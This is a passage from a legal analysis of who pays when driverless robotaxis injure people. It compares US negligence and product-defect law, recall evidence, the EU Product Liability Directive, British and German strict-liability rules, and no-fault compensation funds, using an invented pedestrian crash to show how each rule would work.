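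The argument is weaker still when an ordinary driver would have coped. In November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were weaving across a California freeway to slow traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering this maneuver, but slowing down and staying behind the police. The company has a stronger case when human drivers would also have failed, as in the invented crash.

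When nobody can identify the flaw, Dickinson argues, courts already have several options. They could leave the loss with the victim and her own insurance, presume carelessness, impose strict liability, or compare the software with both humans and other algorithms. The same victim would get nothing under some of these and full compensation under others. He is right that judges have the tools they need, but companies and victims still don't know what to expect.

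### Later updates and recalls as evidence

Robotaxi companies change their software often, so the car will often have improved by the time a victim sues. In federal court, the rule that limits the use of later fixes as evidence in negligence cases also covers product defects, with the same exception when a company disputes whether a fix was feasible. The rule applies only to fixes made after the injury. It exists because companies might hesitate to fix a danger if a plaintiff could use the fix against them.

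California, where many robotaxis operate, bars evidence of safety changes made after an accident, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict product liability claims. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a danger in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one trial. A robotaxi company that can move the case to federal court gets the broader federal bar instead.

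A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, so a recall notice looks like an admission that the cars are defective. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars it was recalling had a defect involving freeway construction zones. Courts disagree about whether to allow recall notices as evidence. Some exclude them as later repairs, while others admit them because recalls are required by law rather than voluntary. Even when a court admits the notice, the plaintiff has to show that the same defect caused her crash.

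One of the two recalls that Waymo filed on November 19, 2026 concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6. Suppose the collision had injured a cyclist. Because the update came after the collision, she could not use it in federal court to prove a defect unless Waymo denied that the update had been feasible. In a California state court, she could show it to the jury as part of a strict liability claim.

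The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into them eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, without a collision. Both recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo still had no software fix for closed lanes and had stopped driving on freeways instead.

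If a car had hit a road worker on November 9, the worker could not easily use the later recall or withdrawal from freeways as evidence. But the July recall came before the crash and dealt with much the same behavior, and Waymo had updated every car by June 29. The worker could use that recall to show that the company knew about the danger and had already tried once to remove it. The worker could also cite the eight earlier incidents, since courts often admit evidence of substantially similar events. The worker would not need to propose better software as an alternative design, because keeping the cars off freeways was feasible all along, and Waymo had done so for a time in the spring.

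Burke Robertson (2024), writing mainly about cars that share the driving with a human, argues that the legal system should recognize and encourage regular software updates, which is a good reason to be cautious about treating each update as an admission. But the California court's reasoning fits robotaxis particularly well. A company that runs thousands of cars with the same flaw will have to pay for the next crash too, so it has strong reasons to fix the flaw whether or not the fix can be used as evidence against it.

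### Judging the fleet instead of the crash

Geistfeld's most original proposal would make much of this evidence unnecessary. He argues that because a single operating system drives every car in a fleet, courts should judge its driving by the fleet's performance, whatever the circumstances of the crash. A company would meet its duty to design a reasonably safe product if testing before launch showed that the properly functioning fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

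The company would also have to warn consumers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing what insurers would charge each year to cover the car. It would still be liable for broken hardware, programming errors, unsafe ways of deploying the cars, and designs that favor customers over bystanders. It would normally be strictly liable for hacking too. Geistfeld suggests that NHTSA turn the safety test and the disclosure into national rules. The disclosure is meant for car buyers, though, so it would be of little use to robotaxi passengers and no use to pedestrians.

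The best argument for the proposal is that safety measures can conflict. If each jury looks only at the crash in front of it, ten juries could fault a company for leaving out ten different changes that together would make its cars more dangerous. A fleet's overall record reflects the crashes a design prevents as well as those it causes.

US courts have been unwilling to accept carmakers' argument that a design is safer overall. General Motors sold pickup trucks with fuel tanks mounted on the sides and argued that they were slightly worse in side impacts but safer in rear impacts and safer overall. Juries largely ignored this and considered only the kind of crash that had occurred, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Courts also kept Honda from defending its all-terrain vehicles by comparing them with snowmobiles and motorcycles. From these cases, Marchant and Bazzi conclude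 that courts would compare a driverless car mainly with other driverless cars, not with human drivers. Smith agrees that the injuries a system has prevented elsewhere will generally be irrelevant to whether it caused the one in question.

As in negligence, a good average safety record is no defense against a claim by the person the car hit, and it does not justify leaving out a cheap change that would have prevented the injury. Marchant and Bazzi add that making the company pay spreads the cost over everyone who uses the product, though they worry that large awards could drive a beneficial product off the market, as was happening to vaccines before Congress intervened in 1986.

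The threshold is also debatable. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports that Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, or one-twentieth as many. By that measure, Waymo would pass either test, although its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in less than six weeks.

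Under Geistfeld's scheme, a road worker hit in one of those lanes would probably recover only if a court classed the car's behavior as a programming error. In its July filing, Waymo attributed earlier incidents partly to software that was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards." The worker's lawyer would call that an error, while Waymo's lawyer would call it a rule of thumb that usually keeps people safe. Geistfeld's approach depends on separating malfunctions from the ordinary mistakes of a working system, and the two are hard to tell apart in learned software.

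Fleet data is most useful as evidence about H, the harm that a proposed change would cause elsewhere. If a company can show that the plaintiff's alternative would have injured more people than it protected, the company should win. But if a cheap change without such side effects would have prevented the injury, the company should not win merely because its cars are safer than human drivers on average.

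### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, while US courts still have to resolve whether it is one. The phrase "put into service" can cover a robotaxi that its maker operates but never sells. Cars already in use by that date generally stay under the old rules, unless a later modification is substantial enough to make them new products.

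Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is close to the American consumer-expectation test. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court can consider its ability to keep learning after release and any safety recall. The victim does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

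The directive makes this proof easier. European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to the other side's documents than US discovery does. Now, once a victim has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

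- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

A further rule may apply to learned software. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A company that cannot explain its own neural network may therefore have to pay for the victim's losses, whereas in most US states the victim bears them.

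Under the directive, a company also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as it controls the software. But a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better version, including an update, came out later.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace its 1989 product liability act, while many other governments were still drafting theirs. If a country is late, its judges must interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Victims' rights could therefore differ between countries for a while.

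In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims that someone ran or supervised an AI system carelessly still fall under each country's own rules. This matters most to victims whose complaint is against a fleet operator that did not make the car.

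### The invented crash

The pedestrian in the invented crash cannot rely on a manufacturing defect, because the hardware worked and the car ran the same software as the rest of the fleet. A failure-to-warn claim would not help, because a warning would not have reached her. She also cannot ask a jury to infer a defect, since an attentive human driver would have hit her too. A consumer-expectation claim might succeed before a sympathetic jury, but a judge could well rule that people do not know from ordinary experience what such a car should be able to do.

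That leaves the risk-utility test, where she can offer the software the company released a month later as her alternative design. Courts do not compare a product with safer ones that came afterward, so she has to show that this design was feasible in time. For an ordinary car, that normally means by the time it left the maker's hands. A robotaxi company keeps control of the car and can update it at any moment, so she has a good argument that the design only had to be feasible by the night of the crash.

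The release date alone will not show whether the better software was feasible on the night of the crash. Waymo's filings suggest that a company can act within weeks. Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first known school bus incident, and it began updating them for construction zones four weeks after it restricted freeway driving in May. A company could therefore have written its fix entirely after the pedestrian's crash, but it could also have had the fix in testing for months.

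If the company's records show that the software was ready and safe to release before the crash, its failure to use the software was a design defect, and she collects $420,000, the same as in a negligence claim under the machine standard. If the software did not yet exist, or engineers were still checking whether it would cause other crashes, she gets nothing. The company would reasonably argue that releasing untested software to thousands of cars would itself have been careless.

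The amount at stake is the same in California, but there the company would have to prove that its design was justified, and she could show the jury the update. Under Geistfeld's scheme, she would get nothing, however little the fix cost, if the fleet had proved at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles and the software had not malfunctioned. Under the EU directive, the later update could not by itself prove the defect, but she could demand the company's test records and ask the court to presume a defect if the company withheld them.

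## Making the company or its insurer pay without proof of fault or defect

Under the rules described so far, what the pedestrian collects depends mostly on what the company's engineers had finished by the night of the crash. Some scholars think that is a poor way to decide who pays her medical bills. They would make the company or its insurer pay because the car hit her, whether or not it drove badly or had a defective design. Britain and Germany already have laws of this kind.

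### The case for paying first

A Louisiana court dealt with a similar crash in 1957, in *Arnold v. Reuther*. A woman hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and a car turning left hit her. She argued that the driver had the last chance to avoid the collision. The court ruled against her because a human being needs a moment to react and cannot detect danger the way radar can. That is a fair excuse for a person but a weak one for a company that fits its cars with radar and can slow its whole fleet beside parked vans after one such crash.

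Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, start from the point that the people inside a driverless car have no say in how it drives, while the manufacturer decides nearly everything. A manufacturer that pays for every injury will weigh that cost against the cost of prevention. It will also have a reason to research ways to prevent crashes that nobody can yet avoid. Negligence and defect rules give it much less reason to do this research, because under them a company owes nothing for a crash that no reasonable company could have prevented.

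Paying without proof of fault also saves legal costs. Abraham and Rabin cite two studies from the RAND Corporation's civil justice institute. The first, from 1986, found that injured people received 52% of the money spent on car-accident cases. The second, from 1987, found that the two sides' legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar. These figures are old, but they come from cases that mostly depended on simple questions, such as whether a driver was looking, and arguing about the design of a neural network will usually cost more.

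Another argument is based on fairness. According to *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, people owe one another a kind of attention that only people can give. Someone using driver assistance still controls the car and can give that attention, so negligence is the right test. A company that replaces the driver has given up the ability to give it, and should pay even if its technology is low-risk. This argument will not persuade readers who care only about how many people get hurt, but it explains why many people would feel wronged if a company's machine injured them and the company owed nothing.

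### A fund that manufacturers pay into

Abraham and Rabin call their scheme "manufacturer enterprise responsibility." Congress would enact it nationwide, overriding state law. It would take effect when Level 4 and Level 5 cars make up about 25% of registered vehicles. Abraham and Rabin admit that this figure is not fixed, but they want to keep existing law while human drivers still cause most crashes.

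The threshold is around 70 million driverless cars, a quarter of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. Waymo has fewer than 5,000, so reaching it could take decades. Waiting until then makes sense for collisions between a driverless car and a human driver, which are the hardest to fit into the scheme, but less so for a pedestrian hit in San Francisco or Phoenix, whose claim involves no other driver.

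A victim would send her claim to the car owner's insurer, which would pass it to a federal fund and earn a commission. The fund would pay or refuse the claim. An administrative judge would settle disputes, mostly by reviewing documents, and a federal court could overturn only decisions that were arbitrary or contrary to law. Each manufacturer would contribute to the fund according to its market share at first, and later according to how often and how badly its cars injured people.

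The fund would pay for any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of the car, up to these amounts:

- all medical costs, less small copayments such as $25 for an office visit
- lost wages up to $1 million, adjusted for inflation
- up to $500,000 for pain and suffering, according to a fixed schedule, if the injury is on a list of permanent or long-term injuries
- up to $1 million to the heirs of someone who dies.

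Buyers could pay extra for higher limits. The fund would not cover damage to people's own property, because they could still insure it themselves. It also would not cover an owner whose own negligence caused the injury, such as failing to install a software update, but the fund would have to prove the negligence. The scheme would exclude Level 3 cars, because deciding whether the person or the system was driving would bring back the disputes that the scheme is meant to end.

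In return, victims would lose the right to sue the manufacturer or its suppliers for compensation, even if the brakes failed. Abraham and Rabin insist on this because, if both routes stayed open, each side would fight for whichever suited it better. They would still let victims seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allows it, and sue an outsider who caused the crash, such as a hacker or a vandal who dropped something from a bridge.

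### Strict liability for unexplained crashes

In 2014 David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed a narrower rule that courts could adopt without waiting for Congress. He thinks product liability law can handle most crashes, including those where a jury can infer a defect from what went wrong. He would add strict liability for the rare crash that nobody can explain. In his example, engineers have programmed a car to avoid hitting a person even if it has to steer into a wall. The car brakes gently instead and hits her, and no one can work out why.

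Vladeck argues that a blameless victim should not bear such a loss, that companies can spread it through their prices, and that a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an expensive search for fault. He would make the carmaker and its suppliers jointly liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Abraham and Rabin think joint liability is unnecessary because companies can agree in advance who will bear the cost, through contracts or the price of parts. They are probably right, since companies already use indemnity clauses to do this.

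The bigger problem is that Vladeck's rule applies only when a crash is inexplicable. Somebody has to investigate the crash to show that, and strict liability is supposed to avoid this expense. The company could also escape liability by finding an innocent explanation. The pedestrian appeared too late for the software to stop the car, so Vladeck's rule would probably give her nothing.

Vladeck also considered making the car a legal person that has its own insurance and that victims could sue directly. Utah bans legal personhood for AI, so this option is unavailable there.

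### Paying the state instead of the victim

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, rejects the assumption that the victim should receive the money. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019; final version in the Journal of Legal Studies, 2020), he models a world in which every car is driverless and every crash involves two of them. In the model, the harm from crashes depends on how safe the cars are and how many miles people travel.

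Suppose two travelers, A and B, collide and lose $25,000 each, so the crash costs society $50,000. If manufacturers are strictly liable for harm to the other car's occupants, A's manufacturer pays B and B's manufacturer pays A. Each manufacturer recovers the money through a charge per mile, so A and B each bear $25,000. Without any liability law, each would also have borne $25,000, as an uncompensated loss. In this model, strict liability doesn't change what each traveler bears, which is only half of the crash's cost to society.

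The expected crash losses of one traveler are:

**k × y × Y × q × h**

Here y is the distance he travels, Y is the distance other people travel, and k converts those distances into encounters between cars. The chance that an encounter ends in a crash is q, which falls as either car gets safer, and his own loss in a crash is h. The cost of the same crashes to society is calculated with 2h instead of h, because the other traveler also loses h.

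A traveler who faces h instead of 2h will buy too little safety. Suppose a better sensor costs $100 a year and reduces expected annual losses by $60 for people in the car and $60 for people in other cars. The sensor is worth buying because it saves $120, but a buyer who gets only $60 of that benefit will not pay for it. For the same reason, he will take some trips that are worth less to him than the expected losses they cause.

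Shavell proposes that each manufacturer pay the state for the harm its cars do to others. A then bears his own $25,000 loss, plus a mileage charge that reflects the $25,000 his manufacturer owes the state. Because A faces the full $50,000, he buys the sensor and skips the trip. In Shavell's model, fault-based liability for harm to other cars can also make cars safe enough, but it does not lead to the right mileage. A careful manufacturer never has to pay under a fault rule, so the price of travel leaves out the harm to others. Shavell also doubts that courts know enough to set good standards for many safety decisions, such as whether sensors should be able to detect black ice.

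Victims would have to rely on their own insurance, which Shavell considers widespread and a cheaper way to compensate people than the tort system. This is often true for medical costs but not for lost pay, and Abraham and Rabin point out that Americans are underinsured against long-term disability. People would also have a reason to hide crashes. If one traveler lost $30,000 and the other $20,000, keeping quiet would save the two of them $50,000 in total. Shavell would therefore require the cars' electronic systems to report every crash.

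His claim that strict liability changes nothing depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that, without liability, buyers would know how safe each car was and pay accordingly. Abraham and Rabin doubt that buyers would compare insurance premiums so closely, and robotaxi passengers know even less about the car that picks them up. If customers cannot judge safety, making the manufacturer pay for crashes gives it a reason to improve safety that the market does not.

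The second assumption is that both sides of a crash suffer similar losses. When a car hits a pedestrian, the people in the car usually lose nothing, so a company that compensates the pedestrian already faces nearly the whole cost. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well for such accidents if the law also penalizes careless victims. His criticism applies better to collisions between two driverless cars under Abraham and Rabin's scheme, where each manufacturer would pay only for people in its own car.

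### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain already makes the insurer pay first. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, whose liability rules came into force in April 2021, the government keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting deaths, injuries and most property damage. The victim, who can be a pedestrian, a passenger or the policyholder, does not have to show that the car drove badly or had a defect.

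The insurer can refuse or limit payment to a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software or skipped an update he should have known was critical to safety. It still has to pay a stranger the car hits, though it may then recover the money from the policyholder. British motor insurance has no upper limit for injuries to other people, whereas a badly injured victim in the United States might run into a policy limit.

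Once the amount is settled, the insurer can claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, including the carmaker. The insurer has to prove fault or a defect, but by then the victim has a right to her money, and the dispute is between companies that can afford experts. The law firm DWF stresses that insurers will need time-stamped data showing whether the car was driving itself. If one company builds, owns and runs the robotaxi, its insurer will usually have only a parts supplier to pursue, and the company will bear the cost through its premiums.

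Unlike Abraham and Rabin's scheme, the British rule still lets the victim sue the company and does not set her compensation by a schedule.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves this rule in place and adds regulation of the companies. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*, the two acts are the main parts of the British system. A company will have to get authorization and take responsibility for how its vehicles drive, and the vehicles will have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the whole 2024 act in force from late 2027.

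Part 5, which creates permits for driverless passenger services, has been in force since May 15, 2026. Until authorization replaces the list, companies come under the insurer rule by having their vehicles listed. In its guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, the government tells applicants to make the case for listing.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, without using the new permits. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible. At that time, no operator had completed even the first stage of London's driverless permit process.

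Britain's insurer rule covers only driving that nobody needs to monitor, so a cyclist hit by a car that a driver was supposed to be monitoring would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. After more than five years, Britain has very little experience of how the rule works.

### Germany: the keeper pays

Germany has held the keepers of motor vehicles strictly liable since 1909. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit and at their own expense, usually the owner. If the vehicle injures someone while in operation, the keeper owes compensation, including for pain and suffering, even if the driver did nothing wrong. Force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, is a defense, but a pedestrian stepping into the road does not normally qualify. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

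The Road Traffic Act caps this strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident at €5 million in total for an ordinary car and €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. A victim with larger losses can claim the rest from anyone she can prove was at fault. She can also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, under rules that the EU's new directive is changing.

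When the company owns and runs the robotaxi, it is the keeper, so German law holds liable the same company that the American proposals target. If a private person owns the car, the keeper's insurer pays first and then has to seek reimbursement from the manufacturer. This difference hardly matters to victims, but it gives the manufacturer a weaker reason to prevent crashes than Abraham and Rabin want, because the insurer recovers nothing unless it can prove a defect or fault.

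### What earlier no-fault systems achieved

Abraham and Rabin take workers' compensation as their model. In the early twentieth century, American states began to make employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and workers gave up the right to sue their employers. Workers usually receive medical care and part of their wages, but nothing specifically for pain and suffering. Abraham and Rabin think this system compensates workers and promotes safety better than tort law, and say that nobody has a significant desire to return to tort.

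Workers' compensation has not ended expensive product cases, however, because a worker who cannot sue his employer may still sue the maker of the machine that hurt him. This is a good reason for Abraham and Rabin to bar claims against parts suppliers as well as carmakers.

No-fault car insurance has a more mixed record. Abraham and Rabin count twelve states with such systems, which let people sue once their losses pass a threshold. Payment can be fast. New York, for example, gives insurers 30 days to pay once they have proof of a claim. RAND estimated in 1991 that a true no-fault system would cut the share lost to legal and administrative costs from 33% to 26%, a much smaller saving than supporters had hoped for.

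In some no-fault states, medical bills outweighed the savings. No-fault insurers often had to pay before health insurers did, and without the cost controls that health insurers use. Michigan required unlimited lifetime medical coverage, had some of the highest premiums in the country, and ended the requirement in 2019. Abraham and Rabin also propose unlimited medical benefits. Their plan includes copayments, but with a suggested ceiling of about $1,000 for a hospital bill, these would do little to control the cost of a catastrophic injury. However, their plan would charge manufacturers, which can prevent crashes by improving the software, while no-fault insurance charges motorists, who may be paying for somebody else's mistake.

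The federal vaccine injury program is closer to Abraham and Rabin's fund. Since 1988, a tax on vaccines has paid for compensation, and families do not have to prove that a manufacturer was careless or a vaccine defective. The law sets a target of 240 days for a decision, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken years. Engstrom's research, which they cite, describes how this and other no-fault systems gradually became more adversarial.

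Many vaccine disputes concern whether the vaccine caused the illness. Causation is easier to establish in crashes, since cameras and sensor logs usually show the car hitting someone. Removing the need to prove fault would shorten many cases, but a fund would still face disputes about how badly people were hurt, whether a sore back came from the crash, and when someone could return to work. Abraham and Rabin admit that paying benefits over time creates a risk of malingering.

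### Would it punish the safer car?

Companies will probably object most strongly that strict liability imposes a cost on driverless cars that human drivers don't bear. A careful driver who hit the hypothetical pedestrian would owe nothing, while a robotaxi company might owe $420,000 for the same crash. If the extra cost raises fares or delays new services, some people will drive themselves instead, and more people may get hurt.

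How much a company would pay under strict liability depends on how much safer its cars are than human drivers. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and are legally at fault for 70 of the injuries. If robotaxis injure 20 people over the same distance, which matches the low end of the 80 to 90% reduction in crashes that Abraham and Rabin cite, a company that pays for all 20 still pays for far fewer injuries than the drivers' insurers do. If payments per injury are similar, the company would pay more than those insurers only if its cars injured more than 70 people. It would still prefer a negligence rule, under which it might pay for only a few of the 20.

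Abraham and Rabin add that this cost would not deter manufacturers much because the profits at stake are so large, and that predictable assessments are easier to plan for than lawsuits. They also suggest a temporary tax credit for buyers of driverless cars, to offset part of the cost of compensating people in ordinary cars after collisions with driverless ones.

Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, goes further in a Cato Institute article, proposing that manufacturers be liable for crashes of all cars, including those that people drive. This would remove the unequal treatment, but carmakers would pay for crashes caused by drunk drivers, whom they cannot control. Germany's approach seems simpler. It makes the keeper of every car strictly liable, so nobody can avoid liability by choosing a human driver, and Germany still built one of the world's largest car industries.

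### Careless victims and crashes the car did not cause

Critics also worry that people will take less care if they know someone will pay for their injuries. Few pedestrians would risk a broken leg for compensation, so the effect is probably small for serious injuries. A stronger objection is that it is unfair to make a company pay in full for someone who ran into the road. British and German law reduce the award in such cases, much as comparative fault does.

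*Liability for Robots* (2021), an economics paper, proposes combining the two approaches. Operators and potential victims would be subject to negligence rules, and manufacturers would pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent. This would give all three groups a reason to take care, but the parties would again dispute the victim's conduct.

Abraham and Rabin would pay nearly everyone in full, with no percentage reduction for careless pedestrians. They would exclude someone so responsible for the accident that her injuries did not "arise out of" the car's operation. One of their examples is a pedestrian who steps directly in front of a driverless car. They expect such cases to be rare, but pedestrians are often hit after stepping into the road, and each would receive either full payment or nothing. A percentage reduction would be fairer and would leave the fund with less to dispute.

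The word "caused" in the British act could lead to a similar dispute. An insurer might argue that if the car drove perfectly, the pedestrian alone caused the crash. But the act covers accidents that the car only partly caused, and it requires courts to treat the car's behavior as if it were the insurer's fault when they reduce an award for a victim's carelessness. Both provisions support the view that a car can cause a crash without driving badly, and the insurer rule would otherwise add little to negligence law. No court appears to have decided the point. German courts have had a century to interpret their broader test, which asks whether the harm arose from the vehicle's operation, and have sometimes applied it even when the car never touched the victim.

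### Smaller awards

Under workers' compensation, employees give up the right to sue their employers, legislatures set the benefits, and employers have a lasting interest in keeping them low. Plaintiffs' lawyers could reasonably expect carmakers to have the same interest. Abraham and Rabin want pain and suffering payments substantially more generous than workers' compensation provides for permanent disabilities, but Congress could set lower ones or let inflation erode them. Abraham and Rabin mention inflation adjustment only for lost wages.

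A high earner with a permanent disability would lose most from the $1 million limit, which may cover only a few years of pay. One argument for the limit is that everyone's car price would otherwise include the cost of insuring the highest salaries. Someone with a moderate injury and no proof of a defect would gain, and there are many more such people. Unlike a cap on damages in ordinary lawsuits, the scheme gives victims something in return for limiting what they can collect, which is payment without proof of fault or defect.

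### The invented crash

Under the British rule, the pedestrian would claim from the robotaxi's insurer. If the court accepts that the car at least partly caused the crash, she collects her $600,000 less 30%, or $420,000, without needing the company's test records. If the court finds that she was the only cause, she gets nothing. She would also get $420,000 under German law, far below the €10 million ceiling. Both figures use the American jury's valuation of her pain and suffering, which British and German courts would probably set lower.

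Abraham and Rabin's fund would pay her $300,000 in medical costs and lost pay, less copayments, with no 30% reduction. Any payment for pain would depend on the fund's schedule of injuries. If she recovered fully, she would probably get nothing more. If she had a permanent injury on the schedule, a payment of more than about $120,000 for it would leave her better off than a $420,000 award.

Legal fees narrow the gap further. If an American lawyer takes a third of her $420,000, she is left with $280,000 before paying for experts, so even the fund's basic payment could be worth more to her than winning a lawsuit. But the fund might refuse her claim because she stepped out in front of the car.

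Under Shavell's rule, the company would pay the state the full $600,000, because he allows no defenses. The pedestrian would receive none of it. If she had health insurance, it would cover most of her treatment. Without disability insurance, she would bear the lost pay herself.

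## Limiting what companies can be made to pay

A company that compensates a pedestrian injured by its driverless car earns nothing from the pedestrians its cars avoid, who don't know that a human driver might have hit them. Supporters of limits on liability argue that if companies have to pay for the crashes their cars still have, without being rewarded for the ones they prevent, they will put safer cars on the road later, and in smaller numbers, than the public should want.

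### Why liability could cost lives

Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor argued in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012) that a driverless car may be safer than an ordinary one and still be a bad business, because responsibility for crashes moves from millions of drivers to a few manufacturers. Marchant and Rida Bazzi believe that an expert can propose a safer design after almost any crash. If so, the manufacturer of a fleet that cut injuries by 80% could still face a plausible claim over nearly every remaining injury.

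More than 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, according to *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (Farrah, 2026), a statement to the Senate by the head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. If driverless cars did a tenth of the country's driving and had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would prevent about 3,100 deaths a year. By this rough estimate, a rule that delayed them for three years would lead to more than 9,000 additional deaths.

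Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modeled a similar choice in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This is good evidence that delay leads to more deaths, but it doesn't show that lawsuits cause delay.

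Some of the industry's numbers need closer checking. Farrah cites an estimate that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with driverless cars could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022. About 13,000 people died on the state's roads in those years, and 1.3% of that is roughly 170, so the estimate can only be right if the cars replace unusually dangerous drivers.

Tort-reform groups, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Tort Reform Association, make a broader case. They describe excessive litigation as a "tort tax" that every household pays through higher prices, which the Chamber estimates at about $4,200 per household in 2022. They object most to "nuclear verdicts," their name for awards above $10 million, because an insurer cannot easily price a risk that depends on how angry one jury becomes. Two juries can also value the same injury very differently because pain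 has no market price. The groups argue that companies can expand with confidence when they can predict their costs.

The point about predictability is fair, but the household figure overstates what limits could save. Much of the money pays for medical care and lost wages, which the victim, her insurer or taxpayers will have to cover if the company does not.

### Letting federal law override the lawsuit

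The most powerful limit is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the state law under which victims sue. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 bars states from setting their own standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covers. But the act also has a savings clause, which preserves state law, so a maker that meets the federal standard can still be liable under common law, the law that judges develop through cases.

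The Supreme Court limited that protection in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was badly hurt when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no driver's airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. The federal standard at the time let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts. The court ruled by five votes to four that her claim could not proceed. Regulators had wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, so that they could compare them and the public could get used to them. A state rule requiring airbags in every such car would have prevented that mix.

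*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked almost identical. A passenger wearing a lap belt in the back of a Mazda minivan died in a collision, and her family sued because her seat had no shoulder belt. The federal standard allowed either type of belt in that seat, but this time the family won the right to sue. Regulators had allowed lap belts mainly because they thought shoulder belts there would cost too much for the benefit, and they did not particularly want to keep both types in use. A federal option therefore blocks a lawsuit only if keeping the option open was a significant aim of the regulation.

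A regulator's decision not to require a safety device does not necessarily block lawsuits either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let the family of a woman killed by a motorboat propeller sue the engine's maker, even though the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them.

These cases give robotaxi companies little protection today, because no federal standard covers how software should drive. NHTSA's recent proposals mostly remove requirements that make no sense without a driver, such as a visible gear indicator. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. According to a law firm's review of federal vehicle rules (Covington, 2026), the agency called whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation "an independent question." The invented pedestrian's claim is about whether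 the car braked appropriately.

This could change, because the Trump administration was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A future rule might let companies choose between slowing down beside parked vans and relying on faster detection, and NHTSA might explain that it wanted to compare the two methods in real traffic. A company that chose faster detection could then argue, as Honda did, that a jury may not punish it for that choice.

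### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would expand federal preemption of state law. The fullest public text is Bilirakis (2026), *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, offered in February. It would require manufacturers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system is safe enough, and to give it to NHTSA on request. A state then could not prohibit, "in whole or in part," a manufacturer that has a safety case from selling its system or introducing it into interstate commerce.

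Under the bill's own savings clause, complying with the safety case duty or the bill's crash-reporting rules "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." States could also keep their traffic laws, insurance rules and general consumer protection laws. This most naturally means that injured people could sue as they do now. The quoted phrase comes from the 1966 act, and crash victims have sued carmakers under that act for sixty years.

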